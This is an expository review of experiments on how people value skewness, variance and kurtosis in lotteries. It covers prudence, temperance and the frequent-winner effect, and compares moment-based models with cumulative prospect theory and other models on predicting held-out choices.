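Bougherara, Friesen and Nauges ran two experiments that varied skewness while holding mean, variance and kurtosis fixed. In both, participants gave the sure amount they considered as good as each lottery. Participants mostly avoided skewness and liked variance in *Risk Taking with Left- and Right-Skewed Lotteries* (2021), but mostly sought skewness and disliked variance in *Risk-Taking and Skewness-Seeking Behavior in a Demographically Diverse Population* (2022).

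| | Laboratory study (2021) | Online study (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210, mostly students | 308 adults, average age 40 |
| Payoffs | Gains and losses, mean €2.50 | Gains only, mean €75 |
| Probabilities | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Skewness | −0.397, −0.105, 0.105, 0.397 | −0.8, 0, 0.8 |
| Kurtosis | 1.17 | 2 |
| Who played for money | Everyone | 15 people drawn at random |

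The online results look consistent with a fixed weight on skewness. As skewness rose from −0.8 to 0 and then to 0.8, the average value of the low-variance lotteries rose from €65.40 to €70.10 and then €74.40. The average value of the high-variance lotteries rose from €62.40 to €67.90 and then €72.50. Each step of 0.8 added €4.30 to €5.50, and higher variance lowered the value by €1.90 to €3.00 at each level of skewness.

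The laboratory results are much less regular. The next table shows the outcomes of the four high-variance lotteries. The low-variance lotteries have the same shapes but half the spread.

| Skewness | Outcomes in euros (probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | Average value, high variance | Average value, low variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.397 | 6.83, −4.28, 7.98 | 3.28 | 2.82 |
| −0.105 | 7.96, −2.26, −5.74 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
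| +0.105 | −2.96, 7.26, 10.74 | 4.03 | 3.36 |
| +0.397 | −1.83, 9.28, −2.98 | 2.95 | 2.42 |

As skewness increases, the average value falls, rises and falls again at both levels of variance. Bougherara and colleagues describe their participants as skewness avoiders because the study compared lotteries skewed in the same direction. If it had compared only lotteries with skewness of −0.105 and +0.105, they would have found skewness seekers. The two changes in direction also rule out Coombs and Pruitt's idea of an ideal amount of skewness, which allows only one peak.

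Bougherara and colleagues noticed that a lottery's value depends on its 10% outcome. This outcome is the best payoff in the lotteries with skewness of −0.397 and +0.105, which people valued more highly than the others at both levels of variance. They suggested that people overweight the least likely outcome, and a rough calculation supports this. Multiplying each high-variance payoff by Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weight for its own probability and adding up the products gives 2.78, 1.44, 3.44 and 2.11 for the four lotteries, which ranks them in the same order as the observed values. The same calculation for the online study's low-variance lotteries gives 72.7, 75.2 and 77.6, which rises with skewness as the observed values do. The same rule can therefore produce apparent skewness avoidance in one study and skewness seeking in the other.

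This rule weights each probability separately, as the 1979 version of prospect theory did for lotteries like these, and it can violate dominance. It also resembles the effect of event splitting. A pie chart of the lottery with skewness of −0.397 shows two winning slices, of 6.83 and 7.98, and one losing slice, while a chart of the lottery with skewness of +0.397 shows one winning slice and two losing ones. People may simply have responded to the number of winning slices.

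The best and worst payoffs explain most of the disagreement too. In the online study, the low-variance lottery with skewness of 0.8 pays between 58 and 108, while the one with skewness of −0.8 pays between 42 and 92. People could have preferred the right-skewed lottery for its higher best payoff or its higher worst payoff. In the laboratory study, raising the skewness from 0.105 to 0.397 lowers the best payoff and leaves the worst almost unchanged. Raising it from −0.397 to −0.105 lowers the worst payoff and leaves the best almost unchanged. People valued the lottery less in both cases. The extremes don't explain the comparison between −0.397 and 0.397, where the right-skewed lottery has higher best and worst payoffs but people valued it less, though the difference was clear only at low variance.

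The price lists could have reinforced this pattern, because each list ran from the lottery's lowest payoff to its highest. Careless participants would on average value a lottery more highly if it had higher extreme payoffs. But Bougherara and colleagues found no tendency to pick the middle row in the online study, and excluding the fastest and slowest participants didn't change the results.

Other differences between the studies may matter, including the participants' ages, the stakes and the presence of losses. Bleichrodt and van Bruggen, whom Bougherara and colleagues cite, found that prudence was typical with gains but imprudence was common with losses. The laboratory paper suggested that its results differed from earlier ones because its lotteries had three outcomes and participants stated values instead of choosing, but the online study had the same features, so they can't explain the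 disagreement between the two French studies.

### Temperance and the dislike of kurtosis

Temperance is to kurtosis roughly what prudence is to skewness. Suppose someone must accept two independent risks with means of zero, and a coin flip decides which of two situations they face. A temperate person puts one risk in each situation instead of both in the same one. If both risks are coin flips to win or lose 10, the temperate choice gives an even chance of winning or losing 10. The other choice gives a 75% chance of no change and a 12.5% chance each of winning or losing 20. Both have a mean of zero, a variance of 100 and no skewness, but the kurtosis is 1 for the temperate choice and 4 for the other.

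The evidence on temperance is mixed. Deck and Schlesinger (2010) reported that their participants were prudent but, if anything, intemperate. In *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions*, Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011) gave choices of this kind to a large demographically representative sample and to undergraduates. Most decisions were temperate as well as prudent and risk-averse, and temperate people held less risky portfolios.

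Deck and Schlesinger argued in 2014 that risk-averse people prefer to combine good things with bad ones, while risk lovers prefer to combine good with good. Both types would then be prudent, adding an extra risk to the better of two outcomes, because the risk-averse person sees the risk as bad and the risk lover sees it as good. With two extra risks, the risk-averse person separates them, which is the temperate choice, and the risk lover puts them together. If this is right, prudence should be more common than temperance, and the share of temperate choices should depend on how many risk lovers the sample contains.

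In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) studied 658 children and adolescents aged 10 to 21 at four German schools and found them risk-averse, prudent and temperate on average. They asked each participant for the sure amount they considered as good as an even chance of 0 or 140, then repeated the question with smaller ranges to trace out a utility function. They measured prudence and temperance from the function's third and fourth derivatives. But every lottery had two equally likely outcomes, so its skewness was 0 and its kurtosis was 1. The participants never chose between different levels of kurtosis, and their measured temperance implies a dislike of kurtosis only if they maximise expected utility.

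Even then, a temperate person won't always prefer the lottery with the lower kurtosis. In the pairs that define temperance, the two options always have the same first three moments, and the temperate one always has the lower kurtosis. But other pairs with the same first three moments can differ in ways that matter more to the person. For example, gambles G and H both have a kurtosis of 2.6. If we change G to pay 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 with probabilities 3/64, 4/64, 34/64, 4/64 and 19/64, its kurtosis falls to 2.36 and its mean, variance and skewness stay the same. A person with square-root utility is temperate, because the function's fourth derivative is negative. They still value H at 47.1 and the new gamble at only 46.0, because the new gamble can pay nothing. Finding temperance in an experiment therefore isn't enough to predict which of these two gambles people would choose.

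### Outcomes seen one at a time

When people learn about lotteries by watching outcomes, they often seem to prefer left-skewed options. Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens (2024) argue that this is mostly a "frequent-winner effect", in which people choose the option that comes out ahead in most comparisons. In repeated independent draws from L and M, M pays more than L 81% of the time, because M pays 100 and L pays 80 whenever neither rare outcome occurs. Someone who counts wins will choose M even if they would have chosen L after reading a description of the two lotteries.

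In seven studies, researchers separated how often an option wins from its skewness by controlling how the outcomes were paired. Suppose two stocks each pay 1, 2 and 3 over three days. If the first pays them in the order 1, 2, 3 and the second in the order 3, 1, 2, the first stock wins on two of the three days, although the distributions are identical. In one study, participants saw 30 pairs of outcomes from two identical normal distributions and tended to choose the option that was ahead in 20 of them. No model that values each option by its own moments can explain this preference.

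Preferences between skewed options shifted in the same way. *How comparison options affect stock buys* (Lorenz-Meyer, 2024) reports that participants who saw stocks' returns day by day mostly chose those that paid best on the most days. When the researchers rearranged the returns so that the lottery-like stocks won more often, participants switched to those. In another study, where each stock won half of the 30 comparisons, people tended to choose the right-skewed one. Olschewski and colleagues took this as evidence of an underlying liking for skewness, which the frequent-winner effect usually hides.

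In *The impact of sampling bias on preferences for skewed distributions*, Vanunu and Newell (2025) proposed another explanation for that result. People who see 60 numbers may remember only the pairs with the largest differences. In a simulation of the balanced study, the right-skewed stock won more often when the sample included only the nine or fewer largest differences, and the left-skewed stock won more often when it included more than ten. Vanunu and Newell also cited an earlier experiment in which people saw only eight rewards at a time, with equal numbers above and below a sure payoff, and preferred left-skewed gambles.

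Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens (2025), in *Reply to Vanunu and Newell*, answered that memory for large differences can't explain the other studies. If people relied on it, they would choose the right-skewed option even when the left-skewed one wins more often, but they chose the left-skewed one. This is a good argument for the frequent-winner effect, but it doesn't show that the remaining liking for skewness is a stable taste. Olschewski and colleagues call for more research on how stable it is when neither option wins more often.

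Prudence also seems to depend on how people learn the odds. *Experiencing risk* (2021) found widespread prudence when people read descriptions of the gambles, but no evidence of it when they learned by sampling outcomes. People who sampled responded strongly to the average of the outcomes they had seen, and less to skewness than people who read descriptions. Some of this difference may come from sampling error.

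But sampling doesn't always remove the preference for right-skewed options. In an exploratory analysis, *The Experience-Experience Gap* compared two tasks in which people learned from experience. They favoured right-skewed options in one task, but this preference reversed in the other, where they learned by choosing repeatedly. The study attributes the difference to how fully each task let people learn the distributions.

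### Mixed groups and other measures of skewness

A defender of moments could argue that people weight them differently, so a group's average depends on who is in it. Some evidence supports this. In *Individual differences in skewed financial risk-taking across the adult life span*, similar numbers of young adults leaned towards right-skewed and left-skewed gambles, while older adults were more willing than younger ones to accept right-skewed gambles. Older participants also made more skewness-seeking choices in the French online study, as did less educated ones. Since most laboratory experiments recruit students, small samples could easily lean either way.

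Bougherara and colleagues looked for such groups in their laboratory data. Their model sorted 117 people into a group that disliked variance and ignored skewness, and 93 into a group that liked variance and disliked skewness. The usual statistical criteria favoured 20 groups, but the team chose two because they were easier to interpret, so the result is not evidence that people come in two types.

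Averaging over people who weight the moments differently can't produce the zigzag in the laboratory results. If each person values a lottery by a weighted sum of its moments, the average value is the same kind of sum with the average weights. When only skewness changes, that average changes in a straight line, so it can't fall, rise and fall again.

The reply also works only if each person is consistent, and the evidence for that is weak outside two-outcome lotteries. In a 2018 article that Bougherara and colleagues cite, Deck and Schlesinger found about as much prudence when they presented the risks as single lotteries as when they presented them as lotteries within lotteries. But people who chose prudently in one format didn't reliably do so in the other.

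Changing the measure of skewness doesn't explain these results either. The zigzag appears among lotteries with equal variance, which standardised skewness and the raw third moment rank in the same order. When the variance changes, the studies disagree about which measure fits. A fixed weight on the raw third moment implies that skewness matters more at high variance, which Brünner, Levínský and Qiu found, according to Bougherara and colleagues. In the French online study, the gap in the raw third moment between the most right-skewed and most left-skewed lotteries was about four times as large at high variance as at low variance, but the gap in their values was €10.10 compared with €9.00. This fits a fixed weight on standardised skewness much better.

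The direction of skewness may matter more than its size. In Ebert's experiment with two-outcome lotteries, according to Bougherara and colleagues, people liked right-skewed lotteries and disliked left-skewed ones, but showed no preference for the more skewed of two right-skewed lotteries. But Åstebro and colleagues found that people took more risk when skewness rose from 1.69 to 2.67.

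## Which models predict unseen choices

In an ordinary collection of lotteries, unlike in matched pairs, the two options usually differ in mean, and most people choose the one with the higher mean whatever else they care about. A moment model could therefore misjudge skewness in some matched pairs and still predict most choices well. The best evidence that it predicts most choices well comes from Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, who compared it with cumulative prospect theory and expected utility on choices they had not used to fit the models.

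### Three models on six data sets

Three of their data sets contain choices from stated probabilities, and three contain choices people made after sampling. One of each kind comes from a tournament that Erev and colleagues held in 2010, in which every problem was a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with two outcomes. The other four have no sure sums and up to three outcomes per option. One of these, from Hey and Orme, contains 16,000 of the 37,720 choices. The others came from Harrison and Rutström, from Hau and Hertwig, and from Frey and colleagues.

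Expected utility had one parameter for the curvature of utility, and the moment model had weights on variance and the raw third moment. Cumulative prospect theory had up to four parameters: the curvature of the value function, loss aversion, and the curvature and height of the probability weighting function. All three used the logit rule.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig fitted all seven possible sets of the three models, from each model alone to all three together, and sorted people among the models in each set. They then chose the simplest set whose average predicted probability for the held-back choices was within 0.01 of the best.

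| Data set | People × choices | Prospect theory | Moment model | Score | Best line-up's lead over expected utility alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described, sure sum against two outcomes | 40 × 60 | 55% | 45% | 0.675 | 0.114 |
| Described, Hey and Orme | 80 × 200 | 100% | 0% | 0.712 | 0.018 |
| Described, Harrison and Rutström | 158 × 60 | 100% | 0% | 0.641 | 0.025 |
| Sampled, sure sum against two outcomes | 80 × 30 | 76% | 24% | 0.759 | 0.046 |
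| Sampled, Hau and Hertwig | 80 × 30 | 0% | 100% | 0.728 | 0.032 |
| Sampled, Frey and colleagues | 70 × 72 | 0% | 100% | 0.682 | 0.021 |

The chosen set of models never included expected utility. Some people may still have behaved much as it predicts, because cumulative prospect theory becomes expected utility when the weights equal the probabilities and there is no loss aversion.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's 100% figures mean that one model, with parameters that varied from person to person, predicted about as well as any mixture. They don't show that each of the 150 people used moments, because the selection rule would leave out a minority who followed prospect theory if including them raised the score by less than 0.01. Even where the mixture had two models, the analysis assigned only 48% of people in the simple described set, and 30% in the simple sampled set, to a model with more than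 99% confidence.

### What the winning models had learned

Hau and Hertwig's data set, in which everyone counted as a moment type, has 30 problems. In 18 of them, one lottery had the higher mean, and between 66% and 88% of people chose it. In the other 12, the means were equal, and the share choosing the higher-variance lottery averaged 51% and ranged from 41% to 60%. With 80 people, chance alone could easily produce that range, so the mean is nearly enough to predict the group's choices.

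Individuals could still have had tastes for variance or skewness, partly because each person saw different samples, but these tastes differed from person to person. An estimated 45% of the people in this data set liked variance and 73% liked skewness. In Frey and colleagues' data set, the figures were 43% and 31%. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig say that average behaviour in these two data sets was closer to choosing the higher mean than in the simple ones. So the moment model did best where its extra terms had the least effect on the average person. That also removes an apparent conflict with *Experiencing risk*, which found that skewness mattered less to people who sampled than to people who read descriptions.

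The lotteries may have contributed to the result. In the two data sets where everyone was a moment type, lotteries with higher means tended to have higher third moments (correlations of 0.32 and 0.52). In the other four, the correlation was negative. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig reply that many people in the simple data sets also followed the moment model, despite the negative correlation. So the correlation isn't the whole explanation, but a positive correlation could still explain why moment types went from a minority to everyone.

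Cumulative prospect theory predicted best on Hey and Orme's lotteries and on Harrison and Rutström's, but its typical weighting function there was almost a straight line, with a median curvature of 0.94 and 1.03, where 1 means no curvature. Only 34% and 25% of people had the standard shape, which overweights small probabilities, compared with 79% in the simple described data set. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig suspect that the standard shape mostly reflects a special attraction to sure sums, which only the simple problems offered. The theory seems to have predicted best on the complex described problems because it could fit people whose weights bent in different directions.

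### Four settings and five models

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig compared five models on lotteries of up to four outcomes in *Variance, skewness and multiple outcomes in described and experienced prospects* (2022). Cumulative prospect theory described 75% of people when the lotteries were simple and the probabilities were stated. When the lotteries had three or four outcomes, models that include a preference for skewness described 57% of people who were told the probabilities and 68% of people who learned about the lotteries by sampling.

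The 57% conflicts with their earlier result, in which everyone who chose between complex described lotteries was classified as a prospect-theory type. The new study used lotteries with more outcomes and compared more models, and either change could have altered how people were classified. A person's type therefore depends on which lotteries they face and which rival models the researcher includes.

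Another result from 2022 makes the types look even less important. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig found that, statistically, 90% of people chose as if they used different models in different settings. But assuming that each person used the same model everywhere made predictions of held-back choices only minimally less accurate.

### How much a score can tell apart

One reason the differences are so small is that people choose inconsistently. Suppose someone chooses L over M 80% of the time. A model with the correct probabilities assigns 0.8 to each choice of L and 0.2 to each choice of M, so its average score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Scores between 0.64 and 0.76 may therefore be near the limit for a model with correct probabilities. A model that gave L a probability of 1 would score 0.80, so averaging probabilities also rewards overconfidence. Scores based on the logarithm of the probability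 don't have this flaw.

Another reason is model mimicry, where one model can reproduce another's predictions with suitable parameters. For example, a person who follows cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters and a logit $\theta$ of 0.1 values L at 56.5 and M at 41.0, so they choose L about 82% of the time. A moment model with $\theta b = 0.29$ predicts the same percentage, so no number of choices between L and M could distinguish the two models.

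G and H can in principle, because they share all four moments. The moment model predicts an even split, and prospect theory predicts that the person takes H 55.5% of the time. The standard measure of how far apart two such predictions are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_{o} p(o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o)}{q(o)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the true model and its mimic give to each option $o$. Here it is about 0.009 bits per choice. After 100 choices between G and H, the evidence would typically favour the true model by odds of less than 2 to 1.

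In *An Ontology of Decision Models*, He, Zhao and Bhatia (2020) applied this measure to 62 models of risky choice. For every pair of models, they generated one model's predictions for 100 random questions and searched for the parameters that brought the other model's predictions closest. Models that transform both payoffs and probabilities, such as the variants of prospect theory, could closely reproduce each other's predictions. Models based on the coefficient of variation, or on variance below the mean, made almost the same predictions as choosing the gamble with the higher mean.

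Other models struggled to imitate the mean–variance–skewness model, possibly because the payoffs in the questions were large. Each gamble paid either nothing or a prize of up to 100, so its variance could reach 2,500. The regression weights from Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's simple described data set imply that each unit of variance lowers a gamble's value by about 0.021. At that rate, a coin flip for 50 is worth 11.9 and a coin flip for 100 is worth −2.5. Valuing the flip for the larger prize less violates dominance, which few other models would do. The moment model is much easier to mimic when payoffs are smaller.

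Cumulative prospect theory also departs from the moment model when the extreme outcome isn't rare. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig cite a finding by Neilson and Stowe that the theory's 1992 parameters can explain both gambling and insurance only if the extreme outcome has a probability below 0.24. Above that probability, the theory may predict that the same person's taste for skewness reverses, while a model with fixed moment weights predicts no change. Lotteries whose extreme outcome has a probability of 30% or 40% would therefore separate the models better than most lotteries in use.

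### Fifty-eight models, one set of tests

He, Analytis and Bhatia (2021), in *The Wisdom of Model Crowds*, compared many more models, 58 in all, on 76,910 choices by 825 people in 19 data sets. All the gambles had stated probabilities. For each person, they fitted every model to nine tenths of the choices and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had predicted every choice once.

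The best models mispredicted about 16% of choices when the gambles had only gains, and about 29% when they mixed gains with losses. A model that combines a deliberate valuation with an emotional one had the fewest errors for gains, and two variants of cumulative prospect theory had the fewest for mixed gambles.

The moment models in the comparison did not do well. He and colleagues grouped the models by mechanism, and those that use a measure of dispersion, such as Markowitz's portfolio theory and the coefficient of variation, predicted worse on average than those that don't. In their reconstruction of the field's history, portfolio theory was the best model for mixed gambles among those that existed in 1952, but two years later Edwards's subjective expected utility, which weights probabilities, beat it by a wide margin.

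The low average may have little to do with dispersion. Models that transform payoffs, as a utility function does, had an average error of 17% for gains and 32% for mixed gambles, compared with 34% and 38% for models that use the money amounts directly, as portfolio theory does. This was the largest difference between any two groups. Of four models that trade off value against a relative measure of risk, the three that transform payoffs predicted better than the one that doesn't. This favours proposals like Bayrak and Hey's, in which people respond to the spread of utilities rather than of money. But He and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of each mechanism, because they tested the models as originally published.

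These gambles had at most two outcomes, so a sufficiently flexible function of mean, variance and skewness could have matched the winning model. The result is evidence only against models that put fixed weights on the moments of the monetary outcomes.

He and colleagues also averaged the models' predictions, giving more weight to models that improved the average on the fitted choices. By a logarithmic score, this average predicted better than the best single model for 72% of people with gains and 88% with mixed gambles. Every model except random choice received some weight, including the dispersion models. But removing all the dispersion models made no clear difference to the average's accuracy, so the other models could make up for their absence.

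Picking the best-fitting model for each person predicted choices worse than using one good model for everybody, because a model can fit 50 or 100 choices best by luck. This agrees with the small loss that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig found when they assumed one model in every setting. It is also a reason to distrust tables that sort individuals into types.

### Competitions and very large data sets

Predicting choices in new problems is a harder test. In the 2010 tournament, teams fitted models to one set of problems and predicted the share of people choosing each option in another. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig compared their mixture of prospect-theory and moment types with the winner for sampled gambles, which combined several models. The mixture predicted the majority's choice in 82% of problems and the winner in 83%. The mixture came closer to the exact shares, with a mean squared error of 0.007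 against 0.019, but it had an easier task because it had already been fitted to two thirds of the same people's choices.

Erev and colleagues ran a larger competition, described in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017), in which teams worked from 90 problems and predicted choices in 60 new ones. The organisers' own model, BEAST, adds a gamble's expected value to the average of a few imagined draws. All outcomes are equally likely in some of those draws, and only whether the outcome is a gain or a loss matters in others. BEAST puts no weight on variance or skewness. According to He and colleagues, the most successful entries in this series of competitions were ensembles or hybrids that combined several strategies, so no pure moment model won.

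*Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (Peterson et al., 2021) uses choices in roughly 10,000 problems, enough data for neural networks to learn a theory's functions instead of assuming their form. One network was constrained to expected utility but could learn any utility function. Another was constrained to prospect theory but could learn its value and weighting functions. The least constrained network, which could combine the numbers from both gambles in any way, predicted choices best when given enough data.

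Peterson and colleagues did not train a moment model, but they also trained a network that values each gamble separately and can use any formula to do so. Every moment model is a special case of such a network, however many moments it uses and however it combines them. This network still predicted choices worse than the one that took both gambles as input together, so how a person values a gamble seems to depend partly on the alternative. Loewenfeld and Zheng's experiment on salience and layout suggests that such effects may come from how the gambles are displayed.

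The newest models are language models. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes one trained to predict choices in Peterson and colleagues' data and give its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned prospect theory in 113 problems and expected utility theory in 19. This is poor evidence about how people choose, because prospect theory is the account of risky choice that appears most often in a language model's training text. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) sets up a test on 1,000 choices between lotteries described in words, with 100 held back for the final evaluation. A moment model can't be applied to these lotteries until someone converts the descriptions into outcomes and probabilities.

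### Why good predictions say little about attention

Suppose a person ignores variance and skewness, and values a gamble at its mean minus a fifth of the distance from the mean to the worst outcome. They value L at 88, since its worst outcome is 10 below the mean, and M at 72, since its worst outcome is 90 below. A moment model fits these two values perfectly, with a weight of −0.011 on variance and 3 on skewness, so this person appears to be a typical variance-averse skewness seeker.

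The weights don't carry over to other gambles. This person values coin flips with a mean of 90 and standard deviations of 10 and 20 at 88 and 86, which implies a weight on variance of −0.007. The person values N at 89 and its mirror image, which pays 95 or 45, at 81, a gap of 8, but the fitted model predicts a gap of 16. With the raw third moment instead of standardised skewness, the model again fits L and M perfectly but predicts a gap of only 2.

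The general problem is that a fitted weight absorbs the effects of anything that varies along with its moment. Suppose the true value of a gamble is $\mu + a\sigma^2 + c f$, where $f$ is some other feature, such as the worst outcome. If $f$ changes on average by $\lambda$ for each extra unit of variance across the gambles in the experiment, a model that omits $f$ will estimate the weight on variance as roughly

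$$\hat a \approx a + c\lambda .$$

Adding $f$ to the model moves the estimate back towards $a$. Changing the collection of gambles changes $\lambda$, so the estimate changes even for the same person. This may explain the odd positive weight on CVaR in the waiting-time experiment.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig checked for part of this problem by measuring the correlation between the lotteries' variance and third moment. It ranged from −0.03 to 0.25 across their data sets, which is low enough to estimate the two weights separately. But those weights could still reflect features the models left out, and none of their three models had a term for the worst outcome or the overall chance of a loss. In sampled lotteries, the frequent-winner effect that Olschewski and colleagues found can also look like a preference for left skew.

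The estimated weights differ between their data sets. Dividing each regression weight on variance by the weight on the mean gives the increase in mean payoff needed to offset one unit of variance. This is about 0.02 in three data sets, 0.04 in Hey and Orme's, and 0.004 in the two complex sampled ones. Differences in currency and stakes could account for some of this tenfold range. Still, a weight estimated from one data set could predict choices in another badly, and testing it on a held-out third of the choices from the same experiment would not reveal this.

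Spiliopoulos and Hertwig suggest that people are sensitive to spread and asymmetry, perhaps through rough estimates, but don't claim that people literally calculate moments or the weights of prospect theory. Moscati, an economist at the University of Insubria, goes further. He argues that people couldn't carry out the mechanisms in behavioural and heuristic models, consciously or not, and that these are best understood as "as-if" models, meaning that people choose as if they followed them. On that view, a moment model only needs to predict choices well, and its success gives no reason to expect a brain region that computes variance, which researchers looked for in the imaging studies.

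People can also appear to dislike variance without having looked at a distribution, as an experiment by Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, shows. Each participant played a supplier who could promote a product to one of two customers. Suppose customer A has a 60% chance of buying, customer B has a 30% chance, and the promotion adds 10 points to either. Promoting to A gives chances of 70% and 30%, and promoting to B gives 60% and 40%. The expected number of sales is 1 in both cases, but the variance is 0.42 for A and 0.48 for B. In general, when the promotion adds the same amount $\Delta P$ to either customer, the difference in variance is

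$$\text{Var}(S_A) - \text{Var}(S_B) = 2\,\Delta P\,(P_B - P_A),$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the total sales after promoting to A or to B, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the customers' initial chances of buying. Promoting to the likelier buyer therefore always gives the lower variance.

Across 2,634 participants and 1,873 problems, people tended to promote to the customer who was more likely to buy when the promotion would raise each customer's chance of buying by the same amount. Prospect theory, applied to the distribution of total sales, also predicted choices well. But half of the participants never saw that distribution, and Hong and colleagues consider it implausible that they worked it out. The best formulas for these participants used the customers' chances of buying after the promotion, which were shown on the screen.

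The other half also saw the probabilities of zero, one and two sales for each option. This should have made the low-variance option easier to find for people who wanted it, but the preference for that option was weaker. Hong and colleagues measured the preference by Cohen's d, here the average departure from an even split divided by the standard deviation of that departure across problems. With the smaller payoff per sale, d was 1.46 for people who saw only the customers' chances and 0.77 for people who also saw the distribution. With the larger payoff, it was 1.76 and 0.73.
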